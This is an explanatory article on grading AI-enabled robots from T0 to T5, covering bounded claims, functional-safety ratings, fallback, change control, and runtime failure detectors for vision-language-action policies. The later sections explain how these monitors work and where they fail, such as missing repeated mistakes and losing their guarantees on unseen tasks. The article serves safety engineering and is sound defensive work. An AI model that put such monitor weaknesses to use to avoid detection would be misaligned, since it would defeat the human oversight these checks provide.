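# Assessing trustworthiness levels for AI-enabled robots from monitoring, fallback, evidence and change control

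## What does it mean to give a robot a trustworthiness level?

A trustworthiness level is a grade for how far people have good grounds to rely on a particular robot for a particular job. Those grounds are hardest to establish for AI-enabled robots, physical machines whose perception, planning or control depends at least partly on learned software. Engineers cannot work out what such a machine will do by reading its learned software line by line. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the company Xspark AI and several universities in China, proposes a scale of six levels. They run from T0, where there is no supported claim, to T5, where a claim stays valid through controlled change.

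A warehouse arm is a good example. In May, the warehouse-robotics company Nomagic (2026) announced that it was bringing vision-language-action models into live operations at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. It is one kind of robot policy, which is any learned function that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions.

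### From camera image to protective stop

When the arm has to move a shoebox from a bin to a carton, the cycle starts with camera images. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA fitted to a packaging cell in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, with cameras on the wrists of two arms and another on the cell. The policy receives the images, the instruction and usually the arm's joint readings. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as π(A | o), meaning that given an observation o, the policy π produces a "chunk" A, a short run of future actions. Chunks typically hold 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). The well-known model π0 computes a new chunk every half second.

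In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a control system for robots in additive manufacturing, a single action consists of seven numbers: three small shifts in the gripper's position, three small rotations, and one value for open or closed. A model on a remote server generates these numbers. The robot moves only after a workstation beside it smooths the numbers, clips them to limits, validates the commands and executes them.

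The controller, which is ordinary software, then fills in the motion between one proposed position and the next, because the arms in the Siemens cell need 500 commands a second, far more than a VLA supplies. The motor drives turn those commands into torque, the arm moves, and the cameras take new pictures.

The protective stop operates outside this loop. If someone steps into the cell, a laser scanner or light curtain signals the arm's safety controller, which halts the arm whatever the policy has proposed. (Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* calls this a "safeguard stop"; "protective stop" is the term in the international robot standard.) The two are kept separate because a policy that observes the cell every half second is mostly acting on out-of-date observations, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in that time.

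So people who rely on the arm rely on the whole system, and the learned policy is only one part of it. "Our VLAs aren't at 99.9% success on their own yet," Nomagic told Kahn (2026) in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*. The company wraps the model in older, conventional robotics software that catches errors and enforces safety. By its own count, using the VLA on the cases where robots tended to get stuck has roughly halved how often they need human help.

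After about ten hours of recorded demonstrations, the Siemens team's policy still succeeded less often than they had hoped. They traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects. A better network using the same cameras would have had the same blind spots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that vision-language-action models in industrial settings cannot run as unconstrained controllers and have to work through certified safety mechanisms, supervisory control and emergency stops.

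### Trust, and what justifies it

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as a user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a situation with some risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is whether the system actually meets the user's requirements in that situation. The paper calls trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness.

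Over-trust means trusting a robot more than its trustworthiness justifies. A packer who has watched a robot arm make a thousand clean picks may start reaching into the bin while the arm is moving, or stop checking the warning light. A manager who under-trusts the arms may post an attendant at each one or have staff redo the arms' work by hand, and so pay for machines that bring little benefit.

Experience alone does not calibrate people's trust very well. In some of the studies that Liebherr and colleagues review, trust fell further after a drop in reliability than it rose after an equal improvement, and false alarms damaged trust more than missed events did. A robot arm that stops for shadows may therefore lose its operators' trust even if it never misses a person. For this reason, a robot's trustworthiness level cannot be based on a survey of the people who work beside it.

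People often confuse trustworthiness with capability, autonomy and safety. Capability is what the robot can do, such as how often it gets the shoebox to the carton, how quickly, and with how many kinds of box. Autonomy is how much of the job the robot does without a person, including recovering from mistakes. International standards define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

A robot's capability, autonomy and safety can vary independently. An arm under remote control by a skilled operator can be very capable with no autonomy. A fenced machine that repeats one fixed motion needs no operator but can do very little. An arm that is switched off is safe but can't do any work.

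The difference between safety and trustworthiness is harder to see. A trustworthy robot must behave well, and somebody must be able to show that it does. A robot arm that has run for a month without hurting anyone may well be safe. But if nobody recorded how often people came near it, the month gives little reason to rely on it. As Yang and colleagues point out, an absence of recorded harm can also come from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

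### The bounded claim

Show it about what, exactly? Yang and colleagues attach every level to a bounded claim, one that holds only for a stated combination of six things. For the warehouse arm, the claim might read like this:

| Part of the claim | Example for the warehouse arm |
|---|---|
| System version | A numbered release of the policy, with named controller software and camera calibration |
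| Task | Move closed shoeboxes of up to 2 kg from a bin to a carton |
| Robot body | One six-joint arm with a two-finger gripper |
| Environment | A fenced cell with fixed lighting and nobody inside while the arm moves |
| Division of authority | The policy proposes motions, the safety controller can always stop them, and only a supervisor may restart the arm |
| Body of evidence | Test results, fault trials and operating records from this set-up |

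The task and environment entries make up most of the operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which a robot is meant to work and has been shown to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it covers conditions such as road type and weather. A robot that handles objects needs a longer list, including tools, payloads, kinds of contact and how close people may come. Yang and colleagues reject labels like "indoor operation" because such labels omit the variables that determine the risk.

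If the warehouse swaps the gripper's two fingers for a suction cup, the arm, the policy and the shoeboxes stay the same, but the seventh number in each action now switches on a vacuum instead of closing the fingers. The new tool may block part of the wrist camera's view, and because its weight is different, the arm may need a different distance to stop. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the company's safety system does not protect the end effector (the tool on the end of the arm) or monitor whether it works. The old test results are still true, but they describe the robot with its old gripper.

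Letting people into the aisle changes the trustworthiness claim, even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the warehouse removes part of the fence so that staff can restock nearby shelves. A box dropped by the arm could now land on someone's foot instead of an empty floor. The arm might still qualify for some work at a lower speed, but that would be a new claim that needs its own evidence.

A new model version is the easiest change to miss, since nothing in the cell looks different. Versions can also change quickly. Zhu and colleagues retrained their policy after each of three rounds of data collection, all within about two weeks on the factory floor. Each retraining produced a new policy, so strictly speaking there were three different claims to support.

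The best argument for being this specific is that learned policies can be brittle in ways their scores don't show. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene. However, the six parts don't settle how big a change has to be before it matters. A new brand of shoebox also changes the task, and a claim so narrow that it lapses with every delivery would be useless to a warehouse.

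### What a safety rating grades

Robot makers already publish safety grades, and it is tempting to read them as trustworthiness levels. They measure something much narrower.

The basic terms come from functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with protective systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, collects the definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm in motion. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function is meant to reach or maintain a safe state for one specific hazardous event. For the protective stop, that event is the arm striking a person who has entered the cell.

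Two standards grade how reliably a safety function must work. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels, from PL a up to PL e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs). Universal Robots notes that engineers can translate one scale directly into the other. PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, covers average rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours, or about 114 years of non-stop running. A dangerous failure means that the protection doesn't work when someone needs it, for example if the arm keeps moving after a person steps in.

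Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* rates each safety function on the company's arms at performance level d (PL d), with fewer than 1.8 dangerous failures per ten million hours. If the system detects a fault in a safety function, the arm stops and its drives lose power. The rating for the finished cell also depends on what the installer adds. For example, a scanner's failure rate must be added to the arm's.

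The arm's PL d rating does not grade the policy, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether the shoebox will reach the carton. If the arm attempts 600 picks an hour and the policy succeeds 99.9% of the time, it still fails about once every 100 minutes. That failure rate is millions of times the stop's, but the two figures count different events, and most failed picks hurt nobody. The rating also does not cover dangers that no safety function addresses, such as a policy that sets a leaking bottle down on someone's food.

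Existing methods offer little help to an assessor who wants to give the policy a PL of its own. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a functional-safety tradition in which engineers analyse hazards and then allocate SILs to safety-related functions, working mainly on hardware and the system software just above it. A VLA belongs to the decision-making layer on top of that software. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, deep-learning models are expected to fall mostly into two classes. In the first, existing safety standards apply only in part and developers need extra methods. In the second, no set of methods known when the report was published would reduce the risk enough.

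According to the same document, designers can avoid this by keeping the AI outside the safety function and separating the two so well that the AI cannot affect it. The ordinary standards then apply to the protective stop. However, showing the two as separate on a diagram may not be enough. The document has an intermediate category for AI that influences a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A clumsy policy that keeps swinging the arm towards the edge of its permitted space would fit that description, because people would depend on the stop far more often, even though the stop would be as reliable as before.

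### Why a yes or no is too little

Liebherr and colleagues count a system as trustworthy when it meets the user's requirements in every scenario within its operating domain. This definition is clear but hard to use, because a single failed scenario makes the system untrustworthy. An arm that sometimes sets a box down and calls for help is therefore rated the same as an arm that throws it.

A yes is not much more informative. Suppose two robot arms both pass, but one works day shifts behind a fence with an operator a few steps away, while the other runs alone through nights and Sundays, as the owner of Brack.Alltron told Kahn his robots do. The second warehouse relies on its arm for much more, including what happens after something goes wrong. The label would not show that difference, or when it had stopped being true.

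A graded level can express these differences, although the T0 to T5 scale is looser than safety grades such as PL d, which comes with a number. Yang and colleagues attach no numbers to their levels and leave the thresholds to future standards for each field. They present the scale as a tool for analysis, not as a certificate.

They name monitoring, fallback, evidence and change control as four things that can each hold a robot at a low level if weak, however general its model is. Monitoring detects when the claim's assumptions no longer hold, for instance because a knock has tilted the camera. Fallback is what the arm does next, for instance when it is holding a shoebox halfway to the carton. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, from fault trials to the safe-success rate, which is the share of trials in which the arm finished the job without an unacceptable violation. Change control determines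 which tests and approvals the suction cup or the retrained policy needs before the arm goes back to work. Without it, the warehouse could have excellent test results for last month's policy and not know whether they apply to the current one.

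## What does each level from T0 to T5 require?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes monitoring, fallback, evidence and change control in a larger scheme. SparkLab, the research group of the company Xspark AI, wrote the paper with Tsinghua University, Peking University, a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and published it on 28 July 2026. The T0 to T5 scale is analytical and not a certification scheme. Future standards for each field would have to set numerical thresholds, an accepted level of remaining risk, the required evidence and rules for independent assessment.

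Xspark AI has a commercial interest in the idea. Xiong Qi, a former self-driving executive at the carmaker NIO, founded the company in 2025 to deliver "trustworthy" AI for robots, according to a July 2026 profile in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), *每天至少接待5家机构！这家物理AI赛道的新兵，正探索“可信”交付！*. Xiong is a corresponding author of the paper, and Chen Tianxing, the company's chief technology officer, is one of the paper's two project leaders. The levels are best read as a reasoned proposal, since the paper illustrates them only with hypothetical robots.

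### Four layers behind a claim

Yang and colleagues sort everything that supports a claim into four layers. The model layer proposes actions. In the warehouse arm, this is the policy that decides where the gripper should go next, ideally with a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. The system layer carries out the actions and contains failures, using the sensors, controllers, motors, brakes and protective stop. The evidence layer consists of the tests and arguments that establish what people can rely on the whole robot to do. The deployment layer keeps the claim valid in daily use by setting who or what may start a task, which assumptions are monitored, and how the warehouse handles incidents and updates.

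The layers are responsibilities, and one piece of software may serve several of them. They also depend on each other. Suppose a knock tilts the arm's camera by a few degrees. The policy then proposes a grasp three centimetres too far to the left, and the controller executes it perfectly. The test results are still genuine, but the engineers collected them with a straight camera. The arm crushes a box even though each part does its job. Yang and colleagues call this non-compositionality, meaning that sound components can form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions don't fit together. Here the deployment layer has to catch the problem, for example with a routine check of the camera's calibration.

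### Five dimensions and a ceiling

The level itself depends on five dimensions, which the authors describe as jointly necessary. The table shows where the four factors fall among them.

| Dimension | What an assessor examines | Factor it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability adequacy | Success, quality, efficiency and robustness on the intended task | None of the four |
| Safety and residual risk | How often and how badly the robot breaks a limit, and who is exposed | None of the four |
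| System assurance | Sensing, control, hardware protection and the response to faults | Fallback |
| Evidence sufficiency | Proofs, statistics, experiments and operating records for this exact claim | Evidence |
| Deployment governance | Authority, intervention, incident response and upkeep of the claim | Monitoring and change control |

Capability and residual risk have no counterpart among the four factors because they describe the result that the factors are meant to protect. A robot arm that drops every third shoebox fails on capability, even with excellent monitors and careful paperwork. If the arm delivers every box but brushes past a worker's head, it fails on safety, and the paper calls this kind of delivery an "unsafe success".

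To combine the dimensions, Yang and colleagues use a ceiling. A robot's level cannot exceed what its least adequately supported safety-critical dimension allows. They put the rule in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let dᵢ be the highest level that the support in dimension i would justify, and let S be the set of safety-critical dimensions. Then the robot's level T satisfies:

T ≤ min { dᵢ : i ∈ S }

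An assessor might find enough support for level 4 in capability, level 3 in each of safety, system assurance and evidence, but only level 1 in deployment governance, because the warehouse keeps no record of policy updates. The average is 2.8, but the overall level can be no higher than T1. The framework does not specify which dimensions count as safety-critical, but it describes all five as necessary, so a cautious assessor would take the minimum over all of them.

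Taking the minimum makes sense because each dimension guards against a different kind of failure. A better policy makes failed picks rarer, but it doesn't change what the arm does with a box that is already slipping. Thorough testing is of little use if nobody knows which version of the policy is running. Restrictive safeguards can't make up for poor capability either. If the arm refused every box it was unsure of, it would be almost harmless but would pack very few shoes.

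The level measures how well people can justify relying on the robot, which is different from how much risk the robot poses. Risk comes in degrees, so a policy that fails a thousand times less often may make up for the risk added by a mediocre fallback. But that failure rate is only as credible as the evidence and change control behind it.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a later proposal from the company Wybe Labs for authorising robots, applies the same logic to numerical scores. In its invented example, a meal-delivery robot in a care home scores 920 for keeping to safety constraints and 857 on a weighted average of eight abilities. But it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. The robot therefore gets a conditional pass and starts work under supervision, despite its high average.

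### The six levels side by side

Requirements are cumulative, so a robot at T3 must also meet everything in T1 and T2.

| Level | What the robot may do alone | What people must do | Monitoring and fallback | What the claim excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, no trustworthiness | Nothing that anyone has grounds to rely on | Disclose the set-up, the help they gave and the known failures | No set requirement | Any conclusion from a lack of visible harm |
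| T1, constrained | A narrow, largely predefined routine | Supervise continuously and handle anything abnormal | Independent physical limits and an emergency stop | Broad adaptation and recovery without help |
| T2, partial | Selected skills with clear bounds, singly or combined | Stand ready to take over in time | Monitoring of task state, system health, timing and known faults, with a stop or other controlled condition | Responsibility for a complete task |
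| T3, conditional | A complete task, including checking the result and recovering from specified problems | Answer requests for help within the time available | Detection early enough to slow down, recover or call someone | Untested tools, objects, kinds of contact and public places |
| T4, high | Several tasks or combinations of skills in a validated domain | Deal with whatever lies outside the defined failures | Protection that survives the loss of the model or network, and a choice of fallbacks | Competence or safety outside the domain |
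| T5, sustained | Work whose limits change as the evidence changes | Govern updates and review the case for each permission | Checks on the claim's assumptions that can restrict or revoke permissions | Universal safety and unlimited autonomy |

Yang and colleagues also list the levels beside the engineering body SAE's driving-automation levels and the robot maker AgiBot's capability stages, but warn that entries in the same row are not equivalent.

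### From a demonstration to a fenced routine: T0 and T1

A convincing video of an arm packing forty shoeboxes in a row can still leave the arm at T0. The company may have picked the best of many takes. Somebody may have refilled the bin by hand between boxes, or an operator out of shot may have steered the arm through the hard ones. T0 means that nobody has established what people can rely on the robot to do, not that the robot is dangerous.

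To reach T1, a robot needs reproducible behaviour under explicit physical limits, not more impressive videos. The limits must be independent of the policy. If the policy commands two metres per second and the limit is half a metre per second, the arm must still stay below the limit. Yang and colleagues list limits on position, speed, force, energy and workspace, together with emergency stopping. Their example is a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace.

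At T1 a person does most of the work that software takes over at higher levels. The operator notices that a box has burst, stops the arm, clears the mess and decides when to start again. T1 can be a reasonable level for a new and poorly understood policy because the physical limits bound the damage and the operator makes the judgements. But somebody has to keep watching, so the warehouse saves less labour than people might expect from a robot.

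### From single skills to a whole task: T2 and T3

At T2 the robot may use selected skills without following a fixed routine. The warehouse arm might choose its own grasp and path for each shoebox, while a person decides what happens when a carton is full. "Partial" means that only some of the robot's abilities are supported by evidence. The same policy may be able to tape cartons shut, but if nobody has tested that, the T2 claim doesn't cover it.

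Moving from T1 to T2 requires adding runtime monitoring, explicit boundaries of authority and a defined response to each known failure. A boundary of authority might let the policy propose picks but never restart the arm after a stop. For monitoring, the engineers could set a 200-millisecond limit on the age of camera images. If the images are older than that, the controller stops the arm and an attendant checks the camera. Yang and colleagues want every monitored condition to have a decision rule, a response, a deadline for that response and someone with the authority to resolve the event. Without a deadline, the response could come too late even if the monitor detects the fault correctly.

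The safety plan at T2 still includes a person. The arm can stop itself when it detects a deviation, but it may miss some deviations, and it may not be able to recover after stopping.

T3 covers the complete task loop. The arm finds the right shoebox, interprets the order, plans the movement, carries it out, checks that the box is in the carton and tries again if the box has tipped over. The paper gives a very similar example of a warehouse robot that does specified pick-and-place work within validated workspaces, payloads and object classes. To move up from T2, the warehouse needs evidence about the whole loop, because separate tests of grasping and placing would miss a grasp that makes the box impossible to place.

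The robot must also detect when its grounds for continuing have run out, and it has to do so while there is still time to act. The condition can be written as:

t(detect) + t(respond) < t(left)

Here t(left) is the time until no safe way out remains. Suppose the grip on a shoebox is failing and the box will fall in two seconds. The arm notices after 0.3 seconds, but the nearest attendant needs 30 seconds to arrive. Calling for help is not enough, so the arm has to lower the box first and then call. If the arm just can't read a label, it can hold still and wait, because nothing gets worse in the meantime. So a T3 claim may rely on people, but an assessor has to know how quickly they actually arrive.

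### Working without immediate help: T4

At T4, the robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without depending on an immediate human response. A warehouse that wants to leave a robot arm unattended needs at least this level. Suppose the arm's policy runs on a remote server and the network drops while the arm is holding a box. At T3 the arm might keep holding the box and call the attendant, but at T4 it would have to reach an acceptable state by itself, perhaps by setting the box down in a tray, moving clear of the conveyor and stopping.

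Yang and colleagues require local protection to keep working after the loss of a planner, learned model, communication service or noncritical sensor. They also expect the robot to choose its response according to the remaining physical margin. It may replan, continue in a reduced mode, unload safely, retreat or end the task. A robot with only one response, such as freezing, would have no alternative when that response was wrong.

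The step from T3 to T4 therefore mainly adds requirements for system assurance and the evidence for it. Someone has to list the failures the robot must handle and then cause them on purpose. For the warehouse arm, that means cutting the network halfway through a lift, blinding a camera and draining a wireless sensor's battery, with both heavy and light boxes. A good record of normal shifts would provide little evidence that the arm can handle these failures, because the network might not have failed once.

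Under this claim, people still have to handle failures outside the defined set, and the warehouse has to accept the remaining risk. The definition of T4 also refers to multiple tasks or skill combinations, although the paper elsewhere allows a narrowly capable industrial system to support a T4 claim.

This kind of independence is still rare outside controlled places. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) ranks robots by how much responsibility they can reliably carry alone. At its highest level, a robot holds a continuing role, such as managing a household's breakfast every day around people's schedules and preferences. To the authors' knowledge, no one has reported a robot doing this in an unstructured environment without human repair. This suggests that a T4 claim for a home robot would need very strong support. T4 may still be possible for an arm in a fenced cell, where engineers control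 the lighting, the boxes and the floor.

### Staying justified through change: T5

A robot can reach T4 in one stable, well-tested configuration. For T5, the people responsible also need a governed process to determine, after each change to that configuration, whether the existing evidence still justifies what the robot is allowed to do. For example, the supplier might retrain the policy, the warehouse might add a second kind of carton, or a new shift might work closer to the fence.

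Yang and colleagues describe the process as a loop: validate, deploy, monitor, diagnose, restrict or update, and revalidate. It includes traceable updates, comparison of old and new behaviour, operating records, lessons from incidents and repeated review of the safety argument. Revalidation can be limited to what an update affects. For example, if engineers can show that a new policy changes only how the arm approaches tall boxes, they retest tall boxes and the permissions that depend on them. The arm may keep packing flat boxes until the results are in.

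T5 is the top of the scale, but it does not require a robot to handle a wide range of tasks or settings. Many other robot scales climb towards independence. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes autonomy levels by the system's responsibility, its operating domain and the amount of human supervision. An arm that only packs shoeboxes could in principle reach T5 if its owners could keep its claim valid through years of updates. A household robot with a hundred skills would not qualify if its makers could not tell, after each update, which skills were still safe. A T5 robot's claim is bounded at all times, and the process is meant to narrow those bounds as well as widen them, including by withdrawing permissions that the evidence no longer supports.

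The top of Wybe Labs' scale is very different. Eide and Holt grade autonomy from A0 to A5, where A5 means operating unsupervised in any conditions. They deliberately provide no way to qualify for A5, because such a claim is "not yet supportable by available evidence".

Under *ARC*, a robot that learns on site can reach A3 at most, and one that learns from a whole fleet is normally held to A2. But a robot whose behaviour changes only through numbered, retested releases may reach A4, the same as a robot with frozen software. Eide and Holt therefore penalise unchecked change, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' scheme, where checking changes helps a robot's rating. A robot arm that retrained itself every night without checks would rate poorly under both schemes.

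### When the level falls

A level describes how strong the justification is now. Yang and colleagues say that progress in model architecture, benchmark scores, generality or autonomy does not raise the level without matching support, and they give four circumstances in which the level may fall.

Evidence can become outdated even if nobody modifies the robot. Joints wear, sensors drift, and workers find shortcuts that the original tests did not include. For example, an arm may brake less well now than when it was tested two years ago.

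Loss of monitoring has a more immediate effect. If the service that checks the camera calibration goes down, the arm may keep working perfectly, but nobody can tell whether it is still within its claim. Runtime monitoring is first required at T2, so under the ceiling rule an arm that loses all of it can support no more than T1 until the service returns. Even T1 requires working independent limits and a person watching.

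An unresolved incident counts against a robot's level because its cause is unknown. When a robot arm throws a box and the engineers can't explain why, they don't know which assumption failed or which other tasks depend on it. Once they have found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix, they have grounds to restore the level.

A change of configuration or operating domain, such as the switch to a suction cup, can lower the level until someone shows which earlier results still apply.

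A lower level only protects people if it changes how they use the robot. An arm that drops from T3 to T1 has to go back to a fixed routine with an operator watching it, and the warehouse may not have an operator free. The paper does not specify how far a level should fall or how quickly. Eide and Holt make some of these decisions automatic. Each of their authorisations covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot that stops meeting its conditions loses one level of autonomy. A minor injury or near miss suspends the authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

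To earn conditional autonomy in Eide and Holt's care home example, a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time. Eide and Holt present these numbers as proposals that still need to be calibrated against real deployments. An automatic rule can downgrade a robot even when the person who would otherwise have to order it is asleep, or is reluctant because they have promised a customer a delivery.

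## How well can a robot's monitors tell that it is going wrong?

Every level from T2 upwards depends on runtime monitoring. Engineers know how to monitor a motor or a camera, but a learned policy is harder to monitor because the commands it issues just before it drops a box can look normal. In tests, the best detectors now catch most policy failures, but they also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. They often do worse on tasks that were not in their training data.

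### What a monitor has to specify

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things that designers should write down for every condition they monitor. Here they are for three monitors on the warehouse arm, with invented numbers:

| | Hardware and timing | Operating domain | Task failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Camera images are fresh | The box weighs no more than 2 kg | This pick is on course to succeed |
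| Signal and rate | Time stamp on every image | Wrist force, 100 times a second | Failure score, twice a second |
| Threshold | Older than 200 milliseconds | More than 2 kg | Score above a calibrated limit |
| Response and deadline | Stop within 100 milliseconds | Lower the box within one second | Pause before the next chunk of actions |
| Who resolves it | Attendant checks the camera | Supervisor decides whether to allow such boxes | Attendant inspects the bin, supervisor restarts the arm |

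Hardware and timing monitors are usually the most dependable, because engineers can state exactly what counts as wrong, such as an image more than 200 milliseconds old. A monitor of the operating domain can be just as dependable when a sensor measures the condition directly, as with weight. But the arm's domain is also limited to closed shoeboxes, and no sensor can measure that directly, so software has to infer from images whether an object is a closed shoebox, and it can be wrong.

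Leaving the operating domain is also different from failing. The arm may easily pack a shoebox in an unfamiliar colour, and it may drop a familiar one. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that reacts only to unfamiliar camera observations, and it raised an alarm in about three quarters of the successful runs. An unfamiliar box is therefore weak evidence that the pick will fail, though it may still be a good reason to stop, since the claim doesn't cover it.

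Some problems build up too slowly for any single alarm to catch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, longer task times, weaker grasps and more frequent human help as signs that the safety margin is shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure. A warehouse could look for these signs by comparing each week's figures with the original test results.

### Reading failure from inside the policy

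Robots often have no sensor that directly detects task failure, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the policy itself. A VLA computes several layers of internal numbers, called features, before it outputs an action. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that these features differ between successful and failing runs. The features of failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and its features moved into that region as it began to fail.

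To build a detector, the team ran each policy many times, labelled every run as a success or a failure, and saved the features e at each step. They then trained a very small network g, known as a probe, to turn each set of features into one number. In one version, the failure score at step t is:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ maps each term to a value between 0 and 1. The score can only rise, and it rises fastest when the features resemble those from failed runs. The calculation takes less than a millisecond, so it can keep up with the robot.

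The weak point is the labels. If the arm works well for twenty seconds and then drops the box, a single "failure" label teaches the probe that the good twenty seconds were a failure too. Three papers from 2026 address this in different ways:

- Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the single label. They train the probe so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one, and so that scores within a failed run are higher after their sharpest jump than before it.
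- Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, marked by hand the moment when each run started to go wrong. To limit the labour, their method trains on these detailed labels for only 15% of the runs from its training tasks, choosing the runs where an early version of the detector was least certain.
- Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train only on the part of a failed run before the failure. They argue that a probe trained on the aftermath learns what a dropped box looks like, which is of little use for predicting the drop.

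### Comparing plans instead of features

A policy that plans in chunks also gives itself away through its plans. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, π0 predicts 50 actions, carries out five and then predicts 50 more. The old and new plans therefore overlap. If the old plan moved the gripper left and the new one moves it right, something may be wrong. A simple measure is the average distance between the two plans over M overlapping actions, where K is the number of actions already carried out:

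c(t) = (1/M) × Σⱼ ‖a(t−1, K+j) − a(t, j)‖

Here a(t, j) is the j-th action in the plan made at step t. STAC, a well-known detector, uses a version that samples many plans at each step. *SAFE* compared it with other detectors using ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks, STAC reached 85% with π0-FAST, a relative of π0, but only 48% with π0 itself.

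Ma and colleagues offer a likely explanation. When π0 fails, it often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, and its successive plans agree almost perfectly. π0-FAST tends to swing about instead, so its plans disagree. A detector based on disagreement will therefore miss failures in which the robot keeps repeating the same mistake.

The 2025 detector by Römer and colleagues raises an alarm only when two signals both stay high over a short period. To measure how unfamiliar an observation is, they train a network on observations from successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate only on familiar scenes, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the unfamiliarity score.

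The other signal is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. The detector samples a batch of plans for the same observation and calculates their entropy, a measure of how thinly they are spread over the possible actions. Variance would be misleading because if the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, a confident policy produces two tight clusters of plans, which together have high variance but low entropy.

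A newer method, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), compares two copies of a policy. It applies to policies that start from random numbers and adjust them step by step until they form an action. The team fine-tunes one model twice on the same data, in a different order each time, then measures how much the two copies' adjustments differ. A large difference suggests that the training data gave little guidance for the robot's current situation.

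### Where to set the alarm

All these methods produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go. Most of these papers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the limit from past successful runs. The simplest form, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
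3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sort the n highest scores, and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Now suppose the next successful run happens under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 runs. It can only exceed the threshold if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, so:

P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

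With 19 successful runs and α = 10%, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 19 scores. The next successful run has at most a 2 in 20 chance of exceeding it. Scores often drift during a normal run, so *SAFE* and several later papers use a threshold that changes with time. It equals the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin, which they set using the same reasoning about rankings.

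With n successful calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). That is about 9% for ten runs, the number both of Römer's teams used for their real-robot tasks. A warehouse operator who wanted no more than one false alarm per thousand good picks would need at least 999 successful runs. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the actual rate will be higher with an unlucky set.

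More importantly, the method gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A detector that gave every run a random score would meet the 10% limit on false alarms but catch only 10% of the failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues fill this gap by calibrating on failed runs as well. They look for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps the false alarm rate below one chosen limit and the timely detection rate above another. If the data can't support both, the method returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of their 14 experiments, depending on the target. Getting no threshold is inconvenient for engineers, but much better than getting one that misses half the failures without their knowing.

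### When conditions shift

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If the warehouse installs brighter lamps, good picks may score higher and set off more false alarms. Failing picks may also score lower and go undetected.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often the guaranteed rates held. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of experiments on tasks it was calibrated for, roughly what one might expect from a guarantee that holds only on average. On unseen tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of experiments. When their joint method returned a threshold, it always met its targets on seen tasks, but it met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in 40–86% of cases. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 experiments, but the drop on unseen tasks is large.

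Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, studied changes a robot might meet in an ordinary workplace, such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They used a real Franka arm, a common research robot, with 148 runs per policy for training and calibration. To help the failure detector handle such changes, they added runs that deliberately included them to both the training and calibration sets. For the π0-FAST policy, this raised the detector's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.75 to 0.81.

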